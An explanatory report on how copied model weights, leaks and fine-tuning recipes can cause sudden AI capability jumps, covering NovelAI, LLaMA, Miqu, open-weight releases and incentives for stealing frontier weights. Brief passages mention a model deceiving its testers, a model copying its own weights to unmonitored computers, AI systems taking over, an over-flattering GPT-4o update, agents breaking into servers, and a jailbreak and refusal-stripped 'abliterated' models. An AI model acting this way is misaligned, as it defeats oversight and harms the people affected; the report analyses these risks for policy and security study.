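# Sudden capability jumps from copyable model weights or fine-tuning recipes

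## What is a sudden capability jump, and what can be copied?

A sudden capability jump is a large rise in what an AI system can do, or in what somebody can do with one, that happens at once rather than over the months or years that earlier progress would suggest. A finished AI model is a computer file, and anyone who gets hold of the file can copy it. Some methods for improving a model are short enough to explain in conversation. So a company, a government or a single person could, in principle, obtain in an afternoon what took others years to develop.

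A copied weights file may let its new owner catch up with everyone else without advancing the state of the art. A fine-tuning recipe may make a model much better at school mathematics but no better at anything else. The larger claim, which needs examining, is that a single file or recipe could lift its holder, or AI as a whole, to a much broader level of ability without the usual gradual development.

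### What a model is, and what it costs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a huge network of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers used in those operations. They start out random, and training adjusts them. Anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

K2-Horizon is a convenient model to study because its makers, a team at an AI university in Abu Dhabi, published nearly everything about how they built it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the team's technical report, reports that the largest of the model's six versions has 379 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill a 758-gigabyte file.

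The K2 team began with pretraining, the stage that used most of the computation and gave the model most of its knowledge. The training program fed the network a stretch of text, compared its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusted the weights to make the right answer more likely. The program repeated this for 450,000 steps, each on about 34 million tokens, for a total of 15.1 trillion. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The team then continued this training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

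Post-training is everything developers do to improve a model after pretraining. For K2-Horizon, this took 13.3 days. The team made five specialists from the same starting weights, for search, office-style knowledge work, software tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions. Each specialist attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training strengthened whatever had led to success, a method called reinforcement learning. The team merged the five sets of weights into one in a few minutes, then trained the merged model on demonstrations of good work. This last step is an example of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. It used about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the pretraining total. Most fine-tuning uses a far smaller share.

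DeepSeek's V3 model gives a rough idea of what K2-Horizon's pretraining cost. The software developer Willison, in *deepseek v3*, noted that the Chinese company trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2.788 million hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computation), at an estimated cost of $5,576,000. The arithmetic needed for training grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of weights used for each token. On that basis K2-Horizon's pretraining needed about two-thirds as much arithmetic as V3's, so a few million dollars is a fair guess for its final run too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs, and that analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

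Copying the trained model takes very little time or equipment. Over a one-gigabit connection, 758 gigabytes takes about an hour and forty minutes. Running the copy takes more equipment, but far less than training the model did. One of the servers the K2 team trained on can hold the whole model, because its eight GPUs have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total.

### From terabytes to a few sentences

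In this report, a copyable artefact is a self-contained thing that one party can pass to another, who can use it without repeating the work behind it. A full weight file is the most complete kind. The smallest K2-Horizon model takes up 2.2 gigabytes and suits a phone. Kimi K3 is much larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and modify the weights. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* put the expected size at roughly 1.4 terabytes, and the released file was about 1.56 terabytes.

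Far smaller is an add-on file that records only changes to a model. The most common technique for making one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model keeps its weights in large grids, and LoRA leaves each grid *W* as it is and adds a correction to it, the product of two thin grids:

*W′* = *W* + *AB*

Only *A* and *B* change in training, so only they need to be stored. A grid of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million numbers, while the thinnest possible *A* and *B* have 4,096 each. For a model with 8 billion weights, the smallest ordinary LoRA file has about 3 million numbers and takes up some 6 megabytes. The file's owner can also attach or detach it at will. *Tina* (2025), a paper on a set of small reasoning models, points out that such an add-on can turn reasoning behaviour on and off without a second full copy of the model.

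In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a correction to a model with 7.6 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. The correction had just 13 adjustable numbers, 26 bytes in all. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. This may overstate the gain, since another table in the paper lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%, which would make the gain less than four percentage points. The 26 bytes are also useless without the 15-gigabyte model they modify. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge it needed and that training mainly changed its style of answering, for instance by making its answers longer.

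Datasets vary widely in size. The K2 team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, nearly thirty times the size of its largest weight file, and a recipient would still have to pay for the training. But a dataset for fine-tuning can be tiny. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which a thousand worked examples were enough to teach a model to reason at length, and another project that needed only one example under certain conditions. A fine-tuning recipe consists of this kind of data, the training method and the settings, and it lets someone else reproduce the improvement.

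Finally, a method can be copied without a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others take only a few sentences. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

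An idea that fits in one sentence can save a lot of computation. The core of the design called mixture of experts is to send each token through a few parts of the network instead of all of it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does not use this design, so every token passes through all 405 billion weights. DeepSeek-V3 uses it and sends each token through 37 billion weights, about an eleventh as many. By Willison's figures, Llama also took eleven times as many GPU hours to train on about the same amount of text. The two models differ in many other ways, but the K2 team made a cleaner comparison. It trained two models on the same data, one of them a mixture of experts (with some further design changes) that uses a seventh as many weights per token. The two finished within a few points of each other on every benchmark.

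Someone who overhears that sentence still needs chips, data and engineers to produce a model, whereas a stolen weight file works as soon as someone loads it.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

People use "jump" for two different events. In a catch-up jump, one holder suddenly moves up to a level that others have already reached. In a frontier jump, the best level anyone has reached rises well above the earlier trend.

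Kimi K3 is a catch-up jump for nearly everybody who downloads it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's information page, reports results close to those of Claude Fable 5, then one of the strongest closed models. In Moonshot's own comparisons, K3 scored lower on a test of difficult software engineering (81.2 against 86.6) and slightly higher on a test of web research (91.2 against 88.0). The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis was slightly less favorable, rating K3 level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. By either assessment, a company with no advanced model could have one the next day, though the best AI in the world was no better than before. An earlier case is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. It came out four months after OpenAI announced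 o1, its first such model, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

The usual definition of a frontier jump comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The paper defines a technological discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would suggest, and expresses its size as the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same gain. In the paper's example, the record rating on a long-running list of chess programs rose in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress in a single step. The size of a jump is partly a matter of judgement, because someone has to choose the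 trend line.

AI Impacts considered the argument that copying can turn one kind of jump into the other, because once a single advanced system exists, its owner can make a huge number of copies at little cost and the world's total supply of intelligence leaps. The group was not persuaded. All software is cheap to copy, yet a new audio player does not transform the world, because it replaces a slightly worse one that everyone already has. Copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it is hard to see how it could start one. This reply is convincing about the frontier, but less convincing about someone making a catch-up jump, who had nothing comparable to replace.

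A "jump" can also mean either a steep rise in ability during one training run or a large improvement from one system to the next. Every training run starts with random numbers and ends with a working model, so ability must climb steeply somewhere within the run. In a conversation quoted in the online post *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the AI researcher Nate Soares compared this to a search engine going from not working to working at least a little. Katja Grace of AI Impacts answered that by a discontinuity she usually means one system doing much better than the system before it. She did not see why a sudden improvement during training would matter if the finished model was only slightly better than its predecessor. Soares did not really disagree. For him the open question was whether progress would come from existing systems improving along their own curves, or from new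 systems, built differently, whose curves are much steeper from the start. From here on, "jump" is used in Grace's sense, for a jump between one system and the next or between what a holder had before and what they have now.

### Depth and breadth

A model can improve in depth, by getting better at one kind of task, or in breadth, by getting better at many unrelated ones. The 13-number add-on, which takes up only 26 bytes, is a clear example of depth. It raised the Qwen model's average across six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining all 7.6 billion weights. But Morris and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to science or creative writing.

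A whole weight file contains everything the model can do, so copying it can bring gains in several unrelated fields at once. Someone who switched to Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2, another strong Chinese open-weight model, would have seen such gains. In Moonshot AI's results, the score rises from 13 to 42 on a test of long software projects, from 41.4 to 63.3 on questions about a large collection of office documents, and from 31.3 to 44.2 on legal research. The gain is much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 91.2 and K3 scored 93.5. The apparent size of the jump therefore depends on the test and on the model the holder was using before.

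No one seriously doubts that copying a weight file can give the recipient a broad jump in capability. It is harder to show that a small fine-tuning recipe can do the same, and a good result on one subject is not enough evidence.

### Warning time and the number of holders

People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI care about jumps for two reasons. One is warning time. If ability grows in small steps, weaker versions of a dangerous system exist before the dangerous one. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *continuity assumptions* gives the example of a developer who regularly tests a model for deception while training it. Under gradual progress, the model takes more than one training step to go from very bad at deceiving people to lethally good. At some point in between, it has deceptive tendencies but is clumsy about them, so researchers can study it and try again. A large frontier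 jump could skip that stage.

A sudden capability jump could also leave one party far ahead of everyone else. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) thought that a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, could take over the world without a step change in the technology, but were less likely to.

The other reason is the number of people who hold a capability, and here catch-up jumps matter more. By the time a strong model's weights are free to download, researchers have usually studied closed models of similar strength for some months, so the ability is no surprise, but the release changes who has it. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) reports a Chinese government figure of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models. This is the number of downloads, not people, and few of those who download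 a model the size of Kimi K3 have the servers to run it. But even a small fraction of that number is far more holders than the handful of companies that train the strongest closed models.

How much danger each new holder adds depends on what they could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability significantly dangerous when it expands who can cause a given harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. The same model may therefore add much more danger when held by a trained expert or a state than when held by a novice. In one biology study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 participants did multistage work in a real laboratory,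 access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they finished.

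## What happened when model weights leaked or were released?

Between October 2022 and January 2024, NovelAI, Meta and Mistral each lost control of weights they had meant to keep private or share with only a few people. Each leak gave outsiders a catch-up jump overnight, but the advantage was either narrower than it first looked or soon out of date.

### NovelAI's image model, October 2022

NovelAI sells subscriptions to an AI story-writing service. On 3 October 2022 it added an anime image generator. Three days later hackers broke into its server and released the model along with its training code. Anyone with the files and a suitable graphics card could then make the same images without paying the subscription of $10 to $25 a month.

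NovelAI had built its generator on Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image model that was free to download, so outsiders already had something to compare the leaked model with. NovelAI said in a technical post that it had made its changes over the previous three months. Stable Diffusion had learned from square crops of pictures, so it often drew people without heads or feet. NovelAI grouped its training pictures by shape, which let the model learn from nearly the whole of each one. It also raised the limit on text descriptions from 75 tokens to 225. The leak therefore saved outsiders some months of work and the trouble of collecting a large set of anime pictures.

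Hobbyists merged the leaked weights with those of other image models, and the origins of the merged models soon became hard to trace. In an online discussion, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, the maker of one merged model replied that it might well contain the leaked weights. The maker had forgotten which models were used in the merge.

The effect was larger in China, where people had no comparable tool. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, explain that policy, language and payment barriers had kept foreign image generators out, and that no Chinese company yet offered one. They collected 197,068 orders from a website where customers commission artists, and compared full-body character drawings, which the leaked model did well, with wallpapers, which it did badly. Relative to wallpapers, the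 average price of a character drawing fell by about 47%, the number of orders more than tripled, and their total value rose by about 76%.

The paper reports these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, but the figures are differences in logarithms, which approximate percentages only when they are small. They could not all be percentages, since a 64% price cut with 121% more orders would have reduced the total. The comparison also covers only two markets, so the estimated effect of the leak includes anything else that happened to character drawing that autumn.

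After the leak, prices fell by about 63% for personal orders but only by about 9% for commercial ones, which demanded more intricate work. Artists who had joined the site before the leak completed 97% of the orders that came after it, so the people who obtained the model did not take over the trade. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because customers kept asking for small changes, which the model could not make without an artist's help.

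The leaked file also stayed as it was in October 2022, while NovelAI developed newer models. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (Ossa, Doğan and colleagues, 2024) describes how NovelAI built its third generation on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. NovelAI eventually published the weights of its first anime model itself, for research and personal use.

### LLaMA, March 2023

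In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each. Meta shared them with approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. In early March, someone posted a download link for the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

The largest LLaMA model took about a million GPU hours to train, according to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). It scored 63.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%. The size of the gain over free models depends on the baseline. LLaMA scored 30 points higher than GPT-NeoX, an earlier free model (33.6%), but only 8 points higher than Google's Flan-T5-XXL, which was also free (55.1%). The best closed models were still ahead. One of OpenAI's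 had reached 77.4%, and GPT-4, which OpenAI announced on 14 March, scored 86.4%. The leak did not advance the frontier, but it gave the public a model that beat GPT-3, the closed model that had amazed people in 2020.

Within days people were running LLaMA on laptops. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a program that compresses the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, a method known as quantisation. This shrank the smallest LLaMA from 13.48 gigabytes to about 4. In his original notes, Gerganov described the program as "hacked in an evening" (quoted in Willison 2023). On 11 March Willison reported running the model on a MacBook Pro.

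LLaMA was still awkward to use because it was a base model, which continued whatever text it received. A user who wanted to know who first walked on the moon had to type the beginning of a sentence and let the model finish it.

Two days later a team at Stanford fixed that for under $600. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They gave samples of these to text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results for three hours on eight GPUs, which cost less than $100. This took 24 GPU hours, compared with the 82,432 that Meta had used to pretrain the same model.

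The five student authors ran a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The test was small and leaned towards tasks such as writing emails. Alpaca also often made things up, and wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Laptop users, who ran a compressed version of the model, may have got worse answers than the test suggested. Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, pointed out that the Stanford team had probably tested the full-size model.

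At the end of March, a group of university researchers called LMSYS released Vicuna. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, which took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) claimed that the model achieved more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's marks for both models' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

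The Vicuna team soon published a more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It includes scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of two-part questions. GPT-4 marks each MT-Bench answer out of 10. GPT-3.5 was the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 48.1 | 4.53 |
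| Vicuna-13B | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 8.99 |

Fine-tuning closed about 71% of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, but only about 22% on MMLU. Vicuna came close to GPT-3.5 on humanities questions but was far behind in mathematics, where it won 18% of its comparisons with other models and GPT-3.5 won 64%. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copy its style better than its ability. People with LLaMA's weights could therefore build a pleasant chatbot for a few hundred dollars, but not one as capable as ChatGPT.

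The leak may also get too much credit. Academic researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, and neither the Alpaca nor the Vicuna team describes using a leaked copy, so both projects might have happened without the leak. But it clearly let people without Meta's approval use the weights. Meta told reporters that it would keep sharing its research openly, according to Fortune (2023), and in July it published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download.

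### Miqu, January 2024

The third leak came in late January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, with 70 billion weights, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Many early testers thought it was Mistral Medium, then the best model sold by the French company Mistral, because the two gave such similar answers. A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2.

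Only compressed versions of Miqu leaked. Hobbyists converted them back to the usual 16-bit format, which could not restore the precision lost in compression, and then fine-tuned the model and merged it with others. They had no licence to use it commercially and no record of how Mistral had trained it. Miqu led other downloadable models for less than three months, until Meta released Llama 3 in April, whose 70-billion-weight version was free and generally stronger.

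### How far behind are open-weight models?

Developers now release model weights deliberately, which has most of the same effects as these leaks but on a much larger scale. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reported that gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, had over 3 million downloads a month.

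The lag between open models and the best closed models roughly limits how big a jump a new release can bring to people who have only open weights. Estimates vary a lot. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which put the lag at 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues gave 6 to 12 months, but they took that range from studies published in 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. DeepSeek's R1 had already beaten that range, trailing o1 by only four months on the kind of reasoning it was built for.

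Kimi K3's lag behind closed models varies by task, which makes any single figure for the lag harder to defend. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot AI concedes the model trails the top closed models overall, but that in Moonshot's tests it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

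The GLM-5 series had already brought open-weight models close to K3's level on science questions, but not on long software projects. People who hadn't used GLM-5 models therefore stood to gain more from K3 than people who had.

These comparisons also leave out models that closed labs have built but not yet put on sale, so an open-weight model can be much further behind the best model anywhere than behind the best one a customer can buy.

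### Does steady release prevent large jumps?

Some people think frequent open releases protect against sudden jumps, because small steps give the public more warning. Criminals and hobbyists will try things that a company's own testers would not, so bad uses come to light early and governments have time to react before a stronger model arrives. A closed model can improve inside a company for months without that kind of testing, and outsiders then see the whole improvement at once.

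Some evidence suggests that outside access helps. The security firm Mindgard took a week to get past the safety training of Kimi 2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, which then gave instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported the problem to Moonshot. It used prompts rather than changes to the weights, so the same approach could have worked on a closed model. Open weights can also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, the closed models Hugging Face tried to use in its investigation misclassified the work as an attack and refused. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. More than 70 companies made a broader version of this argument in a July letter against banning open weights, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed.

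Nobody can take back released weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because other people had copies on their own computers. The Alpaca team had a similar but smaller problem in 2023. It closed its public demo, partly because the content filters were inadequate, but it had already published the training data and the recipe.

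A warning from one open model can therefore help make the next one safer, but it doesn't change the copies already in use. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a label for models whose tendency to refuse requests has been removed. There may also be no warning, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse on its own servers, but nobody can monitor models on private machines this way. Casper and colleagues point out that even researchers struggle to find out how people use open-weight models.

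Steady release probably makes the steps between public models smaller. It does much less to prevent a jump inside a closed lab, though it may show what slightly older models can do when misused. As a safety measure, it suits harms that start small and visibly, such as fraud or clumsy hacking, but it is poorly suited to biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could be catastrophic.

### The Mythos incidents of 2026

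The "Mythos leak" of March 2026 was a leak of documents, although it is sometimes grouped with the LLaMA and Miqu weight leaks. Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because it had set up its website's content system to make uploaded files public by default. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) explains that these included drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model. Two versions of the draft differed only in the model's name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other. Readers learned that Anthropic had finished training the model and planned to release it slowly because of its hacking ability, but they could not run it.

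In April, unauthorized users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. This is more serious than reading a draft, because someone with access can use the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic can cut off access. Neither incident is reported to have released any weights.

The leaks from NovelAI, Meta and Mistral all became known because somebody posted the files publicly. A government or criminal group that copied a leading lab's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so public leaks are a poor measure of how often such thefts happen.

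## What would a thief gain from frontier weights or training methods?

Someone who broke into a leading AI company could steal a finished model's weights, the methods for training such models, or both. In their study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief could use stolen weights immediately, whereas a stolen method comes without a model but can improve every model the thief trains from then on. They therefore rate some methods as more valuable, in some respects, than any single model.

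The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that makes language models much better at following instructions. People choose the better of two answers, a scoring model learns to predict their choices, and training rewards the language model for answers that score highly. Researchers published the core technique in 2017. A thief who had learned it earlier could have improved each language model they later trained, but the theft would not have given them a model to run. The benefit would also have come slowly, because hardly anyone in 2017 had a language model worth applying it to.

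A thief without the chips, data and engineers to make full use of a method could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer, or use it to fix one weakness. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think post-training methods and techniques for running finished models may deserve particular attention, because a small team has the resources to apply them to an open-weight model.

For a developer who does have the resources, better methods substitute for chips. The study cites an estimate that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of new methods lets a developer do with one chip what would previously have taken nearly three.

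### Why valuable methods leak easily

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list six properties of an insight, four of which affect how hard it is to protect. One is size, since a single employee can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a whole training system. Another is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A third is the medium. A training recipe may exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and a thief can target the least protected copy.

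The fourth is observability, or how much outsiders can work out from the product. A subtle training trick may be invisible from outside, but according to the study, outsiders easily notice insights such as the idea of a reasoning model. That may be part of why DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 so quickly.

The other two properties affect what the insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life, which can range from weeks to years, is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it.

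The study found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism, for example, is important but short, which makes it harder to defend than a large, complicated insight. The experts the study consulted worried most about people, such as employees who talk too freely at parties and conferences or spies who recruit them. Most of the 20 experts were from security and only one listed AI research as a specialty, so their views on how secrets get out deserve more weight than their views on what the secrets are worth.

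Dean (2025) estimates in *Security Forecast* that the most useful findings of the past month would fit in about one kilobyte of text, while a set of frontier weights takes up about two terabytes. Dean calls this a millionfold difference, but the figures give a ratio of two billion. A company can protect weights by keeping them on a few guarded servers and limiting how much data leaves the building. It can't contain its training methods this way because, by Dean's estimate, roughly 1,000 employees have broad access to a leading company's methods and could probably reproduce them from memory.

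### What the weights leave out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argues that a thief who has a model's weights needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network, and hardware to run the model. An engineer can remember the architecture, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

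That makes one copy cheap, but a thief who wants an automated research staff needs many. Suppose 200,000 copies each produce 50 tokens a second around the clock. At half a cent per thousand tokens, they would cost about $4.3 million a day, or $1.6 billion a year. The price is old and the speed is a guess, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of copies. Chips can't be copied like files, so a thief with a tenth of the victim's hardware can run about a tenth as many copies.

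The weights also leave out most of what the thief would need to build the next model. They show how the developer arranged the network, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the weights can also reveal some of the other techniques used to build it. They don't contain the training data, the tasks and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, or the records of failed experiments. But if a company had trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get some of its secrets by asking the model about them.

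A thief would also have to replace the software that companies build around a model. Some of it lets the model search, run code and carry out long tasks, and some serves many users efficiently from the same chips. Free versions of much of this software exist, so this is probably the easiest gap to fill. The thief would also escape the company's monitoring. Such monitoring let Anthropic catch and ban users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, CBS News reported.

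### Why steal weights at all?

Because the file leaves out so much, it isn't obvious why anyone would steal it. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers the possible motives and finds several of them weak. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. It also wouldn't learn much about how to do AI research. It might sell the file to another government for $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that many buyers would pay that much if open-weight models are only a few months behind.

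Other motives are more plausible. A thief could train away the model's safety behaviour and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. An activist might publish the weights on principle. A state probably wouldn't, because the developer could prove the theft, for example if it had trained the model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Banerjee also includes the possibility that the thief is the model itself, copying its own weights to unmonitored computers.

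Banerjee finds theft by a government most convincing when the developer has not released the model and it makes AI research much faster. In the post's hypothetical, OpenAI uses a future GPT-8 internally, and it speeds up research fivefold. A country that stole it could speed up its own research by the same factor and might overtake everyone. If the model didn't speed up research, Banerjee thinks stealing it may not be worth the risk, since the victim would tighten security and the thief might get only one chance.

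This seems right about which model to steal, but the fivefold figure overstates what the thief would gain. AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If the victim gets a fivefold gain with its own data centres, a thief with far fewer chips should expect less from the same model.

### Which needs protecting first?

In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI companies needed to strongly protect their training methods years before their weights. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe would do little for China. An AGI's weights would be far more dangerous, he thought, but they did not exist yet, while the methods for building one were already being developed at American companies.

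Aschenbrenner and Banerjee agree that the worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just as research is about to speed up dramatically. Aschenbrenner's point about methods mainly concerns timing, and it gets weaker as models take over more of the research. He also wanted companies to start protecting both methods and weights at once, because he expected it to take years to build protection for weights.

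Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping methods secret could benefit the United States as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He expected methods to improve roughly threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage would require a lead of about two years, and a hundredfold advantage about four. For a developer nine months behind, the leader's newer methods would be worth a little over twice as many chips. He also expected other gains, including a breakthrough that would overcome the shortage of training text, and a single breakthrough could add more than the yearly trend would.

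He was more hopeful than the RAND experts that companies could keep such secrets. He pointed out that trading firms manage it, although people in the industry told him that an hour's conversation would be enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. He estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough.

Secrecy has protected the leading AI labs less than Leopold Aschenbrenner expected. He predicted that open models would fade as those labs stopped publishing and pulled far ahead, a forecast that *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts as his clearest miss. The labs' methods may have leaked, or rivals may have found them independently. Developers can also learn from a competitor's product. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* reports that researchers found "suggestive but inconclusive" evidence that Chinese companies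 had used American models' written reasoning to improve Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

### A developer nine months behind

Simple arithmetic shows how much a thief's gain depends on whether the stolen model speeds up its research. Suppose a developer is nine months behind the leader when it steals the leader's best model. Until then, each side has made one month of progress per month. The table gives the thief's position in months of progress at that pace, based on the better of the stolen model and the best model the thief has trained itself. All the numbers are illustrative.

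| | At once | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief gains only the model | Level | 6 behind | 9 behind |
| Model doubles the thief's research speed, but not the leader's | Level | 3 behind | 3 ahead |
| Model doubles both sides' research speed | Level | 9 behind | 9 behind |
| No theft; model doubles the leader's research speed | 9 behind | 15 behind | 21 behind |

A thief who is nine months behind the leader and steals only the model catches up immediately, then falls behind because the leader keeps improving and the stolen model doesn't. After nine months, the thief's own models are as good as the stolen one. From then on the thief is nine months behind, as it would have been without the theft.

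If the stolen model doubles the thief's research speed and the leader's speed stays the same, the thief catches up after nine months and is three months ahead after a year. Banerjee worries about this kind of overtaking, but it's hard to believe that the leader would own a model that doubles research speed and not use it.

Once both sides use the model, the thief's own work stays nine months of ordinary progress behind the leader's. The leader now makes that much progress in four and a half months, so the gap is shorter in calendar time. In this case, stealing the model mostly keeps the thief from falling further behind. Without the theft, the thief would have been 21 months behind after a year.

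The arithmetic assumes that the thief cannot build on the stolen model. If the thief could keep training that model as well as the leader does, it would stay level with the leader even without any speed-up. It would probably need the leader's methods to do that, so it has good reason to steal both the weights and the methods. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to get the weights has probably taken many of the methods already.

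Doubling the overall speed of research would also be hard for a model. AI 2027, a forecast that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and half to more computation. A model that doubled the speed of progress on methods alone would make overall progress only one and a half times as fast. The thief would then need 18 months instead of nine to catch up with a leader who got no speed-up.

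### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Chinese spies already collect OpenBrain's methods regularly. Stealing the weights is harder, and China's leaders think they may manage it only once. They could steal Agent-1, which makes OpenBrain's progress on methods 50% faster, or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

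They wait until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, an unreleased model that triples OpenBrain's progress on methods. This is very close to the theft Banerjee considers most worthwhile. DeepCent then has to work out how to run Agent-2 efficiently before the model can speed up any research. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies have been taking American companies' methods all along, but Russia has little use for them because it has no major AI project of its own.

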